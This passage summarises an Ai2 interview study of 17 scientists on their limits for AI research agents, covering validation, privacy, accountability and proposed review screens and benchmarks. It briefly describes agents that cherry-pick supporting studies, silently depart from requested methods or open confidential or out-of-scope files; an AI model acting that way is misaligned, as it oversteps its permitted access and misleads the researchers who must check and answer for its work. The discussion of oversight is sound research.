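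Ai2, an AI research institute in Seattle, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), which groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

Several researchers already compare AI-generated answers with the original publications instead of trusting summaries. They worry about confident answers with subtle mistakes and tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed. These are hard to see in a finished paper, so a useful review screen would list the rejected sources, the changes to the method and the files opened, along with the results.

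Some of these concerns don't fit the interval formula. If an agent opens confidential patient records, a review the next morning can't restore the patients' privacy, so the agent needs permission first. Somebody also has to be accountable for the published finding even if the system almost never makes a mistake, so at least one careful reading is necessary however long the calculated interval is.

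One early-career biologist limits their use of AI while learning skills they hope to teach to future students. This affects *p* in the long run, because people who have never done an analysis themselves will find it harder to notice when an agent does it badly. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common such views are. Ai2 wants scientists to help write benchmarks that test, for example, whether a literature review overlooks contradictory evidence or a coding agent opens files outside its permitted scope. Software could then check for some of these problems during a run, leaving the reviewer more time for questions of scientific judgement.
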